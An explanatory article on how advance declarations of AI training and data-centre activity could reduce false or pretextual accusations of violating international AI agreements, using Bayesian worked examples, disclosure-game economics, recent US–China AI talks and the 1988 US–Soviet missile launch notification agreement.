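# Declaring AI activities in advance to prevent suspicion of treaty violations

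## Why lawful AI work can look like a violation

Advance declaration of AI activities is a proposed arrangement between states that have agreed to limit AI development. Each state would tell the others beforehand about its large AI projects and where it runs them, so that nobody mistakes lawful work for cheating or falsely presents it as cheating. No such agreement exists, but the idea borrows from two similar practices in arms control. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of certain missile launches. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, declare industrial plants that handle chemicals that could be used to make them.

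In a declaration, a state formally tells other states or an international agency what it has, does or plans. Governments have a particular reason to want declarations about AI, because under an agreement the same chips in the same building can do both permitted and prohibited work.

Suppose a country opens a large new data centre and runs it at full load for a month. The operator may be running a finished AI model to answer customers' requests or do tasks for them, which engineers call inference. Or it may be carrying out a training run, the computation that produces or further develops a model, on a scale that the agreement forbids. A rival government has to decide which is happening before anyone has seen what, if anything, the data centre produced.

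### What an agreement might restrict

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. One of their example rules limits the total computation used in a training run, though they do not claim this is the best rule. They suggest that an ideal agreement might allow dangerous development only after international approval of a safety case (a reasoned argument that the system is safe), but they find that goal hard to discuss while AI safety is so poorly understood. They use computation as a proxy for danger because the size of a run sometimes corresponds to its risk, and because lawmakers have already written rules based on it. They add that states may later need to cover inference too, or further training after the main run.

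The level of the ceiling is a question for the draft treaties. Such a rule restricts how the chips are used. Owning them, housing them and switching them on all remain lawful, but using too many operations on one model is a violation.

Computing work is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Suppose the new data centre has the computing power of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors (100,000 H100-equivalents), and each H100-equivalent sustains 400 trillion operations a second. A thirty-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the site can perform roughly 10^26 FLOP a month. A rival that has counted the chips can do the same calculation to find the largest training run the site could have completed on its own that month, but the result would be the same if the chips had only answered customers' questions.

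A low figure does not prove that a site is compliant either, because operators can split one large run among many data centres. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips per data centre as an example. If an agreement banned large runs, they expect that a state trying to cheat would use covert methods like this, and that inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Many ordinary commercial sites could then come under suspicion.

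### What a rival can see

Much about a data centre is visible from outside. Satellites can photograph the construction site, the substation and the cooling plant. New grid connections and heat from the cooling equipment are signs of power use, so an analyst can often judge whether a site is idle or busy. Job advertisements and the movements of known engineers are evidence of hiring. Chip purchases go through a small number of manufacturers and, where the seller's government requires export licences, through that government as well.

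Governments already draw conclusions about each other's AI industries from chip orders. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, remarked on "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he took this as a sign that China was trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Weak orders would be equally consistent with a country already getting enough computing power elsewhere. Chinese companies can, for instance, rent chips in data centres abroad, though the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November. Rented chips do not appear among the renter's purchases.

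All these signs indicate computing capacity, but they don't show what the chips are computing. Power consumption looks like the most promising clue because it varies with the type of work, but Scher and Thiergart judge that classifying chip activity by such non-invasive measures is likely to be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive inspectors. They are more optimistic if inspectors get temporary access to the code, which a rival watching by satellite does not have. They also doubt that anyone can reliably find secret data centres and would rather track chips through their narrow supply chain, which shows a government where the chips are but not what they compute.

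People inside the building do know, and the same paper rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective. But a secret informant is less useful in a public dispute, because a government can seldom publish what the informant said without exposing them. The public case against a data centre will therefore tend to rest on evidence about its buildings, power use and invoices.

### Mistaken and pretextual accusations

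Suppose now that the data centre spent its month serving customers, and that the rival announces a violation all the same.

The rival's analysts may have made an honest mistake. They saw a new site, a jump in chip deliveries and a month of heavy power use, and they knew that a cheater would show the same signs. They may also have thought that missing a violation would be far worse than raising a false alarm. An intelligence service has good reason to lean towards suspicion if it believes a forbidden model could upset the military balance.

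The charge may instead be a pretext, made for another purpose by an accuser who either does not believe it or does not care whether it is true. A government might want an excuse to leave the agreement because its own companies are ready for a larger run, or a justification for new export controls. A pretextual charge can still turn out to be correct, because "pretextual" describes the accuser's attitude to the evidence, whatever the facts about the data centre.

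When lawful AI work looks like a violation, an honest analyst can mistake it for one. A dishonest accuser can also make the same charge knowing it is false, and other governments cannot tell this from an honest mistake. The ambiguity also helps real violators, because outsiders cannot disprove the claim that they were serving customers.

Better information can correct a government's mistaken belief that a violation has occurred, provided it arrives before the government acts on that belief. If the accusing government was never trying to find out the truth, information can help only by reaching third parties, which makes the charge harder to maintain in front of them.

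A dispute in September 2026 shows how such an exchange looks to those third parties, although it did not involve a treaty. The National Security Agency and two other arms of the US government alleged that six companies from China had run "malicious campaigns" to take the output of leading American models, a practice the industry calls distillation. The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that China called the accusation "groundless". The agencies may well be right, but a government that has only the two statements cannot tell, and will probably side with whichever country it already trusted more.

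### Facility lists, permitted categories and advance notice

States could use three instruments to narrow the ambiguity, and each of them would change something different about the month at full load.

A facility list is a standing register of declared sites, which each state updates at fixed intervals. The new data centre would appear on it with its location and number of chips, so a satellite picture of the building would come as no surprise. Scher and Thiergart begin with a similar approach. In one version of their scheme, states report their chips, inspectors visit and count them, and security cameras help to confirm that the chips stay where they are. A list of this kind does not show what the chips are used for.

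A permitted category is a class of activity that the parties agree beforehand to treat as lawful. If serving customers with finished models (inference) is a permitted category, heavy use of a data centre is no longer a ground for complaint in itself. The parties would still have to tell inference from training, which is a separate technical problem.

Advance notice is a declaration of one planned event, sent before it begins. It suits a training run that is below the agreement's size limit but large enough to alarm a rival. The government would announce the dates when the site will run at full load and the size of the model it will train, and the rival would then see roughly what it had been told to expect. The agreement therefore needs a reporting threshold, the size above which a state must declare an activity. This threshold must be below the limit, because otherwise no lawful run would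 have to be declared.

All three have the same drawback. They create a new way for a state to break the rules, which is failing to declare an activity it should have declared, whatever the activity's purpose. If the data centre did nothing all month except serve customers, but an official forgot to put it on the list, the state has committed a breach that a rival can point to, even though the centre's owner would have done nothing wrong without the duty to declare.

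### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China, which have the most powerful AI models, have begun to talk about warning each other, but have not discussed any of these instruments. Their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that in May 2026, after President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue. Around that time, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, was working on a light but formal mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of incidents. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on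 AI Incidents* presents this as a relatively achievable goal.

Something like it followed in September. Bessent told reporters on 20 September that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Late on 25 September, at the close of a summit in Washington between Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump prefers that term to artificial intelligence), due to meet next by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what notifications each side would give. China's account also included the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026)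 pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

This kind of channel gives notice only after something has gone wrong. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked specialists what would be likely to trigger a notice, and they named events such as an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. If the new data centre trains its model without mishap, there would be nothing to report through such a channel, whether or not the training was lawful.

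Named contacts and emergency procedures might help once a suspicion has arisen. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that they could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. But that depends on somebody answering. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Public statements in November added little about planned work. On 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries were establishing the direct channel and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Exchanging these practices would not oblige either side to say which models it is building. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff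 the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks, according to Chinese state media in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the same day that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans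 in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is unclear from press reports of the Shenzhen meeting whether the dialogue held its November round.

The "guardrails" could eventually include limits on training and duties to declare it, though Trump's other remarks make that seem less likely. After the September summit, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and said of its lead over China, "I'm not looking to open it up." Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

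Under the terms made public by late November 2026, no state has to notify another in advance of a training run. If a government ran a new data centre at full load for a month, it would not have to tell any other government why.

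## How a declaration changes the weight of evidence

If governments had to declare what their data centres were doing, a rival would see the same buildings and power use as before, but it would also know which busy sites the other government had declared. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much that knowledge should change the rival's suspicion of a treaty violation.

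### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a rival watches 10,000 site-months (a site-month is a month of work at one data centre), and the agreement requires a declaration for each. The operator is violating the agreement in 2% of the site-months. The rival looks for a suspicious signal, such as a new site running at full load soon after a large chip delivery. The signal appears in 90% of violations but also in 30% of lawful site-months, because ordinary commercial work looks much the same from outside.

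There are 200 violations, and 180 of them produce the signal. So do 2,940 of the 9,800 lawful cases. When the rival sees the signal, the chance that it is looking at a violation is therefore:

P(violation | signal) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.30) = 0.018 / 0.312 ≈ 5.8%

The signal almost triples the suspicion, but about 94% of alarms are still false.

Suppose governments now have a duty to declare. Assume that they declare lawful work 95% of the time and fail to declare the other 5% because an official forgot or made a mistake. Violators file a false declaration as cover 20% of the time, claiming for instance that the site only serves customers, and otherwise stay silent. Assume also that filing a declaration does not affect whether the signal appears. The 3,120 signals then divide as follows.

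| | Violations | Lawful cases | Chance of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, declared | 36 | 2,793 | 1.3% |
| Signal, undeclared | 144 | 147 | 49% |
| All signals | 180 | 2,940 | 5.8% |

A declaration cuts the suspicion from 5.8% to 1.3%, and a missing declaration raises it to 49%. The average over all signals is still 5.8%, because there are still 180 violations among 3,120 signals. The rival benefits because it can concentrate on the 291 undeclared cases and leave the other 2,829 alone, though it will then miss the 36 violators who lied.

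About half of the undeclared signals are innocent lapses. Without the scheme, a rival would have put the chance of a violation at 5.8% for each of those 147 operators, but their clerical failure to declare raises it to 49%. The rival could sensibly open an inquiry into every undeclared signal, but if it announced a violation each time, it would be wrong about half the time.

### What the result depends on

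The 95% and the 20% are guesses, and the result is sensitive to both. A declaration multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.2. A missing declaration multiplies them by 0.80/0.05, which is 16. Other guesses give other results:

| Lawful cases declared | Violations falsely declared | Chance of violation, declared signal | Chance of violation, undeclared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
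| 95% | 20% | 1.3% | 49% |
| 99% | 20% | 1.2% | 83% |
| 80% | 20% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.3% | 54% |
| 95% | 50% | 3.1% | 38% |
| 95% | 95% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

How much suspicion falls on undeclared activity depends mostly on how reliably honest governments declare theirs. Lawful activities greatly outnumber violations, so even a small rate of failure to declare them produces as many undeclared signals as all the violators together. If honest governments go from declaring 95% of their activities to declaring 99%, their lapses fall from 147 to 29, but each remaining lapse looks much more suspicious. Honest error rates under existing arms control regimes are probably the best guide to how often such lapses would occur.

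How much a declaration reduces suspicion depends mostly on how often violators file false ones. If they do so half the time, there is still a 3.1% chance that a declared signal comes from a violation. If they file false declarations as often as compliant parties file true ones, a declaration doesn't change the chance of a violation.

### Why unchecked statements carry little weight

If filing a declaration is easy and nobody can expose a lie, a government that is breaking the agreement will file the same declaration as one that is complying. Both want their rivals to believe that their sites are serving customers.

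Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and cannot be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) model a sender who knows a fact and sends such a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. They found that the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. The message is more informative when the two sides want similar things.

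According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture *Cheap Talk*, a sender and receiver with identical interests can share everything. If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, talking leaves both no better off than "babbling", in which the messages have no content. Two AI rivals are somewhere between these extremes. Each would like an advantage over the other, but both lose if a false alarm destroys an agreement they want to keep. Unchecked declarations may therefore be worth something between governments that both value the agreement. They may be worth least when one government is thinking of cheating, which is when the other most needs them.

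In the laboratory experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), senders conveyed less information as their interests diverged from the receivers', as the model predicts, but their messages were still more informative than it predicts. It would be unwise to expect the same candour from a government hiding a forbidden training run.

A false declaration usually carries some risk, however, because it leaves a written statement that an inspector or a whistleblower may later contradict. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, statements that the receiver can verify, where the sender may hold things back but cannot lie. An AI declaration would fall between the two, and inspections would move it towards the verifiable end. In the example, inspections are the reason to hope that violators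 lie 20% of the time rather than 95%.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out what inspectors would have to check, starting from a distinction that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, makes between correct and complete declarations. Checking correctness means finding out whether a declared site did the work its operator claimed. Checking completeness means looking for large undeclared uses of AI chips, either at a known data centre or at a hidden one.

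Baker and colleagues suggest six largely independent ways to expose false declarations. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress, so an agreement signed soon would rely mainly on the methods that depend on people. They rate the effectiveness of all three of those as unclear, so 20% may be optimistic.

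### Why silence becomes suspicious

If inspectors could check every statement, a government could stay silent but could not lie without being caught. A rival could then learn a good deal from its silence.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may not lie on the label but may leave it blank. If a box held three apples, he could write "at least three" and charge more than for an unlabelled box, so buyers can conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. By the same logic, "at least six" means exactly six. Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, so the seller does best to state the true number.

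A rival should assume the highest figure that a vague AI declaration allows. If a government says only that a training run used between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, the rival should assume 10^26, because a government with a smaller run would have gained by declaring a lower figure.

The argument works only for claims that an outsider can check. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy", which no third party can easily verify. A declaration that a site is doing "peaceful research" resembles the promise. A declaration of how many chips a site has and the dates they run at full load is closer to the count of oranges, and a rival can reasonably hold it against a government if it doesn't make one.

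Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but not falsify them. This holds because the salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never accept a buyer's estimate that is lower than the full data would justify. A rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average, so if he never underestimates a product, he cannot overestimate one either. The salesman has therefore effectively told him everything that matters. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" because the buyer assumes that any missing information is unfavourable.

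In the data-centre example, extreme scepticism is justified only if every lawful operator's government declares. The declaration rate then rises from 95% to 100%, the 147 innocent lapses disappear, and every undeclared signal is a violation.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Inspectors who could visit only ten of a hundred sites would be in a similar position if the host government chose the ten. They would learn more by choosing the sites themselves.

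### When silence may be innocent

Milgrom points out that his result depends on the extreme assumption that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Without that assumption, a silent seller might have nothing to report.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's earnings. One answer is that investors do not know whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with a bad forecast can keep quiet and pass for one who has none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that full disclosure does not occur in such models because the sender, here the manager, cannot prove that he has no evidence.

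A government might also have nothing to declare because the work was below the reporting threshold. Suppose we change the example so that 30% of the lawful cases that produce the signal are too small to need a declaration, but the rival cannot tell which ones. Signals without a declaration then come from these 882 cases, 103 lapses and 144 silent violations, and the chance that one comes from a violation falls from 49% to 13%. Violators can therefore hide among small operators, though a threshold based on something a rival can observe, such as the number of chips on the site, would make this harder.

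A government may also be silent because it does not know what its companies are doing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a listener in such cases as doubting both the facts and whether the speaker knows them. Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government that fails to report a violation could be treated as complicit, since with good channels of communication it should notice the violation before international inspectors do. That inference is fair only if the government had a way of finding out. A government that passed laws requiring large AI companies to report to it would find it harder to explain later silences by claiming ignorance.

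Protecting secrets is another innocent reason for a government to stay silent. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes that when disclosure has a downside, some people will withhold information even if everyone knows they have it. A description of a training run can give away a company's methods, and a list of data centres can serve as a list of military targets. Baker and colleagues take the second risk less seriously, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They consider details of how a company uses its chips much more sensitive than the chips' location. A rival should therefore be slower to infer guilt from a government's silence about training methods than from its silence about a data centre.

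### Accusers who do not care about the evidence

These calculations assume a rival that wants to know the truth. A government looking for an excuse to leave the agreement will allege a violation whether the chance of one is 1.3% or 49%, so its accusation is not evidence that one occurred.

Declarations might still help by making it harder for an accuser to persuade other governments. This matters only if accusers need those governments' support, and there is some evidence that they do. Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs*, asks why powerful states so often coerce through international organisations when they could act alone. He argues that foreign leaders and their publics learn something about the coercer's intentions and the likely consequences from a neutral institution's involvement, and that this information determines how much support the coercer gets. *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism*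 examines the UN sanctions on Libya between 1992 and 2003, when both sides lobbied third-party states over whether to support the sanctions. A government that expects to act alone without repercussions would have less reason to care what third parties think.

Third parties differ in how likely they think a violation is before they see any evidence. In the original example, suppose that an ally of the accuser starts at 20% and a friend of the accused starts at 0.5%. The signal alone raises these estimates to 43% and 1.5%. If they also see a declaration that they trust, the estimates fall to 14% and 0.3%, so even the accuser's ally should doubt the charge. If the activity was undeclared, the estimates rise to 92% and 19%, so the ally is almost certain of a violation and the friend seriously doubts the accused's innocence for the first time.

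The result changes if the third parties do not trust the declaration. If they think violators file false declarations as often as honest governments file true ones, their estimates go back to 43% and 1.5%.

The scheme can influence only third parties who can see the record. If the two rivals send declarations only to each other, one can deny receiving what the other claims to have sent. Filing with a neutral agency would settle whether a declaration existed and when it arrived, even if the agency could not check whether it was true.

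The date of evidence matters because compliance can change. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, model a sender who obtains one piece of evidence about a changing situation and chooses when to reveal it. The sender discloses good news at once if the evidence carries a verifiable date, but otherwise may hold it back and later present it as fresh. Similarly, a government could produce an undated certificate of a clean inspection long after the work at the site had changed.

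Building trust is harder than arranging access, because much of the relevant information is secret. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to check declarations of chip use with technology that protects company secrets. At its strictest setting, the technology would reveal only whether the site complied. Rival countries could examine the equipment together before relying on it, but a third country that took no part would have to trust the result.

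*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a related idea, in which special hardware in data centres keeps verifiable records of what the chips do. These records could help settle a dispute about a particular incident during training or testing, but not an accusation that the forbidden run took place somewhere without the hardware.

Accusers face a similar problem when their evidence is secret intelligence. Baker and colleagues list as one of its disadvantages that third parties have difficulty verifying it. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that a suitably equipped international organisation can analyse and act on intelligence that a state will not publish for fear of exposing its sources. Other countries then have to rely on the organisation's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

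LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes a demand that the IAEA disclose the origin of any outside information it uses and be ready to defend its credibility before the agency's governing board. LobeLog took the demand as a sign of limited confidence in the intelligence member states had supplied about Iran, but noted that nobody had proved any of it fabricated.

Publishing everything also has drawbacks. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations often weakens international rules, because it shows governments how common violations are and makes each violation look more threatening. An open register of AI declarations would publicize honest lapses along with violations. It might be better to publish when each declaration was filed but keep unresolved discrepancies confidential for a while, although this would also give a real violator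 more time.

An accuser acting in bad faith also has the advantage of choosing its case. Suppose a country runs 100 large sites, all lawful, and each has an independent 5% chance of being left undeclared by mistake. The chance that officials declare every site is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Even with a 1% lapse rate, there is a 63% chance of at least one omission. The accuser can ignore the declared sites and publicise the missing one, much as the United States did with omissions in Iraq's 2002 weapons declaration. A third party that hears only about the missing site may put the chance of a violation near 49%. It should put the chance much lower if it can see the full register and knows that the accuser went through all 100 sites to find one omission.

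## How advance notice of missile launches works

On 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching long-range missiles, and Washington and Moscow have done so since. Both countries test the missiles that would carry their nuclear weapons, and in its first minutes a test can look like the start of an attack.

### What the 1988 agreement requires

The agreement covers every launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), whatever the purpose. The launching country must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile or its warheads will come down. The U.S. Department of State publishes the full text, which has six short articles.

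The details in a notice can be quite vague. For a submarine launch, the launching country need only name a sea, a bay or a quadrant of an ocean (about a quarter of it), so the submarine stays hidden. The country gives coordinates for the impact area but decides how large to make it. It does not have to give the hour of launch, the type of missile or the reason for the test.

A notice stays valid for four days, counting from the planned date. If the launch slips within those four days, or the launching country cancels it, neither side has to send anything more. A longer delay requires a new notice. Long delays happen. Russia apparently postponed a test of its new Sarmat ICBM at least twice before launching it on 12 May 2026. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, inferred the postponements from airspace closures that Russia had announced in April, according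 to Soha's *Nga đã chuẩn bị cho vụ phóng tên lửa RS-28 Sarmat mới* (2026), an article on a Vietnamese news site.

The agreement sets no limits, so either country could launch a missile every day and still comply, provided it sent the notices. There are no inspections, and either side can leave on 12 months' written notice. The notices help a government avoid mistaking a test for an attack, but they don't help it judge whether the other side has broken a limit in another treaty.

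### Gaps in the earlier agreements

Earlier agreements had already dealt with some launches. The State Department's history of the 1988 agreement explains what each of them left out.

| Agreement | Launches that required notice | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures, 1971 | Those leaving national territory in the other party's direction | Tests at home or in other directions |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Those endangering ships or aircraft on or over the high seas | Any duty to say that the hazard was a missile |
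| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | Multiple ICBM launches, and single ICBMs leaving national territory | Single ICBMs at home, and all SLBMs |

The 1971 agreement did not cover tests inside the Soviet Union, which was an important omission because the Soviets could fire an ICBM from one end of the country to the other. Russia still tests ICBMs this way. In the Sarmat's first successful test, in April 2022, the dummy warheads landed on the Kamchatka peninsula in Russia's far east. The 1988 agreement required notice of that launch.

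In 1982, President Reagan proposed advance notice of all ICBM and SLBM launches. The Soviet Union at first refused to consider such measures apart from a full arms treaty, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a history of launch notices by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026). By 1988 both sides had put very similar wording into the draft of START, a treaty to reduce their nuclear arsenals. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), the United States suggested in mid-May that the two sides agree on the notices separately, so that they would not have to wait for START, which was not finished until 1991. The Soviet side accepted on Sunday 29 May, with a draft close to the American one, and the foreign ministers signed the agreement two days later.

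### From the sender to the radar operator

The notices travel between two offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital. The two governments created the centers under a separate agreement in 1987 and opened them on 1 April 1988. In its introduction to that agreement, the U.S. Department of State describes them as a supplement to diplomatic channels and to the hotline between heads of government. They exchange routine messages and have no role in managing a crisis.

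On 20 May 2026, the US military fired an unarmed Minuteman III ICBM from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. A public navigational warning suggested that it was heading for the usual target range at Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands (Tingley, 2026, *US military test-launches nuclear-capable ICBM from California (photos)*). The 1988 agreement would have required the American centre, in the State Department, to send Moscow the date, launch area and impact coordinates at least a day before the launch.

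The message goes over a dedicated satellite link to the Russian centre, which is in the Ministry of Defence. In 1988 the link connected two fax machines of the same model. Devices at each end encrypted the pages with random data from floppy disks, and each country supplied the other with the encryption keys through its embassy. A second channel let the operators type messages to each other about the transmission, and a printer kept a record. The two sides later replaced the faxes with scanned files. Each centre writes in its own language, so the Russian staff read the notice in English.

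Someone in Moscow must then pass the notice to the crews who watch for incoming missiles, but neither agreement specifies how. Each government runs its own centre and staffs it as it sees fit, and the duty to notify ends when the message reaches the other centre. A Russian notice arriving in Washington must also pass from the State Department to the military.

If the relay works, the crew knows what to expect. Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst, said in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) that notices let early-warning systems assess a launch beforehand and respond "in tracking mode". When a missile rises from California on the expected date, the operator can compare its launch point and heading with the notice. If the missile were on course for Moscow instead of Kwajalein, it would not match the notice, and the notice would give no reassurance.

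### Why the arrangement works

A missile launch suits advance notice unusually well. It is over within about half an hour, so a short message can describe the whole event. A training run, by contrast, can last for months and gives no comparable sign that it has started.

Both countries can also observe launches themselves, with satellites that detect the heat of the engines and radars that track the missile's path. A government that failed to send a notice would expect the other side to see the launch anyway, and a false impact area would be obvious within minutes. The receiving country can therefore check that the notices are correct and complete without sending inspectors.

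The notices also give away very little. The other side's sensors would detect the launch point and approximate target anyway, so the notice only supplies them a day early. More intrusive arrangements have not lasted as well. START required each side to announce which radio frequencies a test missile would use to broadcast its flight data, and whether the data would be encrypted. Alberque and colleagues note that START's provisions on flight data lapsed in December 2009, while the simpler notices continued.

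A country could try to use a notice as cover for an attack. But a notice describes launches towards a particular place, and a surprise attack on another nuclear power's forces would probably need many missiles flying towards many targets. Radar crews would see the difference, though perhaps only minutes before the missiles arrived.

A country can give notice of a launch that is an attack. Russia notified the United States in 2024 before it fired an Oreshnik missile at targets in Ukraine, according to Alberque and colleagues. Western governments generally describe the Oreshnik as an intermediate-range missile, which the 1988 agreement would not cover. Washington could learn from the notice that the missile was not aimed at the United States, but the notice did not protect Ukrainians in the target area.

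### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

In January 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an attack with American submarine missiles. Norway had given advance notice of the launch, but by the usual account the notice reached the Russian government and not the radar crews.

The 1988 agreement did not apply, because Norway was not a party to it and a research rocket is neither an ICBM nor an SLBM. Norway had given notice openly and on time, but the government that received the notice did not pass it on to the crews who needed it.

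The same thing could happen to a notice under the 1988 agreement, which does not require the receiving government to confirm that its radar crews have seen the notice. A duty to confirm would help, as would occasional drills in which one side sends a test notice and the other reports how long the notice took to reach the radar stations.

Alberque and colleagues write that crises such as the rocket incident strengthened the desire for more openness about missiles. In 2000 Russia and the United States agreed to a much more ambitious measure, a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. A Russian officer puzzled by a launch could have asked an American in the same room. Talks stalled over funding, liability, tax and Russian objections to American missile defences, and the two sides eventually gave up without opening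 the centre. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries have lasted, while broad and intrusive ones have often failed.

### The agreement in 2026

The 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to notify each other of launches and has no expiry date, so the requirement did not end when New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Alberque and colleagues cite a State Department report of April 2025 which found that the agreement remained in force independently of New START. Korotchenko, speaking on the day New START expired, credited that treaty with the exchange of launch notices and urged both countries to continue the exchange.

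Russia says it still sends launch notices. When reporters asked whether Moscow had told other countries about the Sarmat launch in May, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov answered "of course". *Песков* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, also reports that the United States was among the countries notified. In August the Russian foreign ministry said it exchanged such notices with Washington on a reciprocal basis, according to *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), from the state outlet RT.

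These are Russia's own statements, and the notices are confidential. Alberque and colleagues infer from the absence of accusations that both sides still comply. That inference is reasonable, because each country would detect the other's launches and would have little reason to keep quiet about repeated failures to give notice. The absence of accusations is weaker evidence that notices are never late, because the two centres could settle an occasional late notice privately.

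The agreement still covers only two of the three largest nuclear powers. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", words that also appear in the preamble to the 1988 agreement. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

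### Other launch-notice agreements

China has agreed to exchange launch notices with Russia but not with the United States. China and Russia signed their agreement in 2009, and Russia's parliament extended it in 2021 until 2030, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. Alberque and colleagues say China is reluctant to make such an agreement with the United States because it worries about the secrecy of its operations and American intelligence gathering.

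India and Pakistan reached an agreement in 2005, and the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code on missiles, dates from 2002. Their rules differ from the American and Soviet ones:

| | US–Soviet | India–Pakistan | Hague Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches covered | ICBMs and SLBMs | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | Ballistic missiles and space rockets |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours | 72 hours before a five-day window | No fixed period |
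| Recipient | The other party's risk reduction centre | The other party's diplomats | All members |

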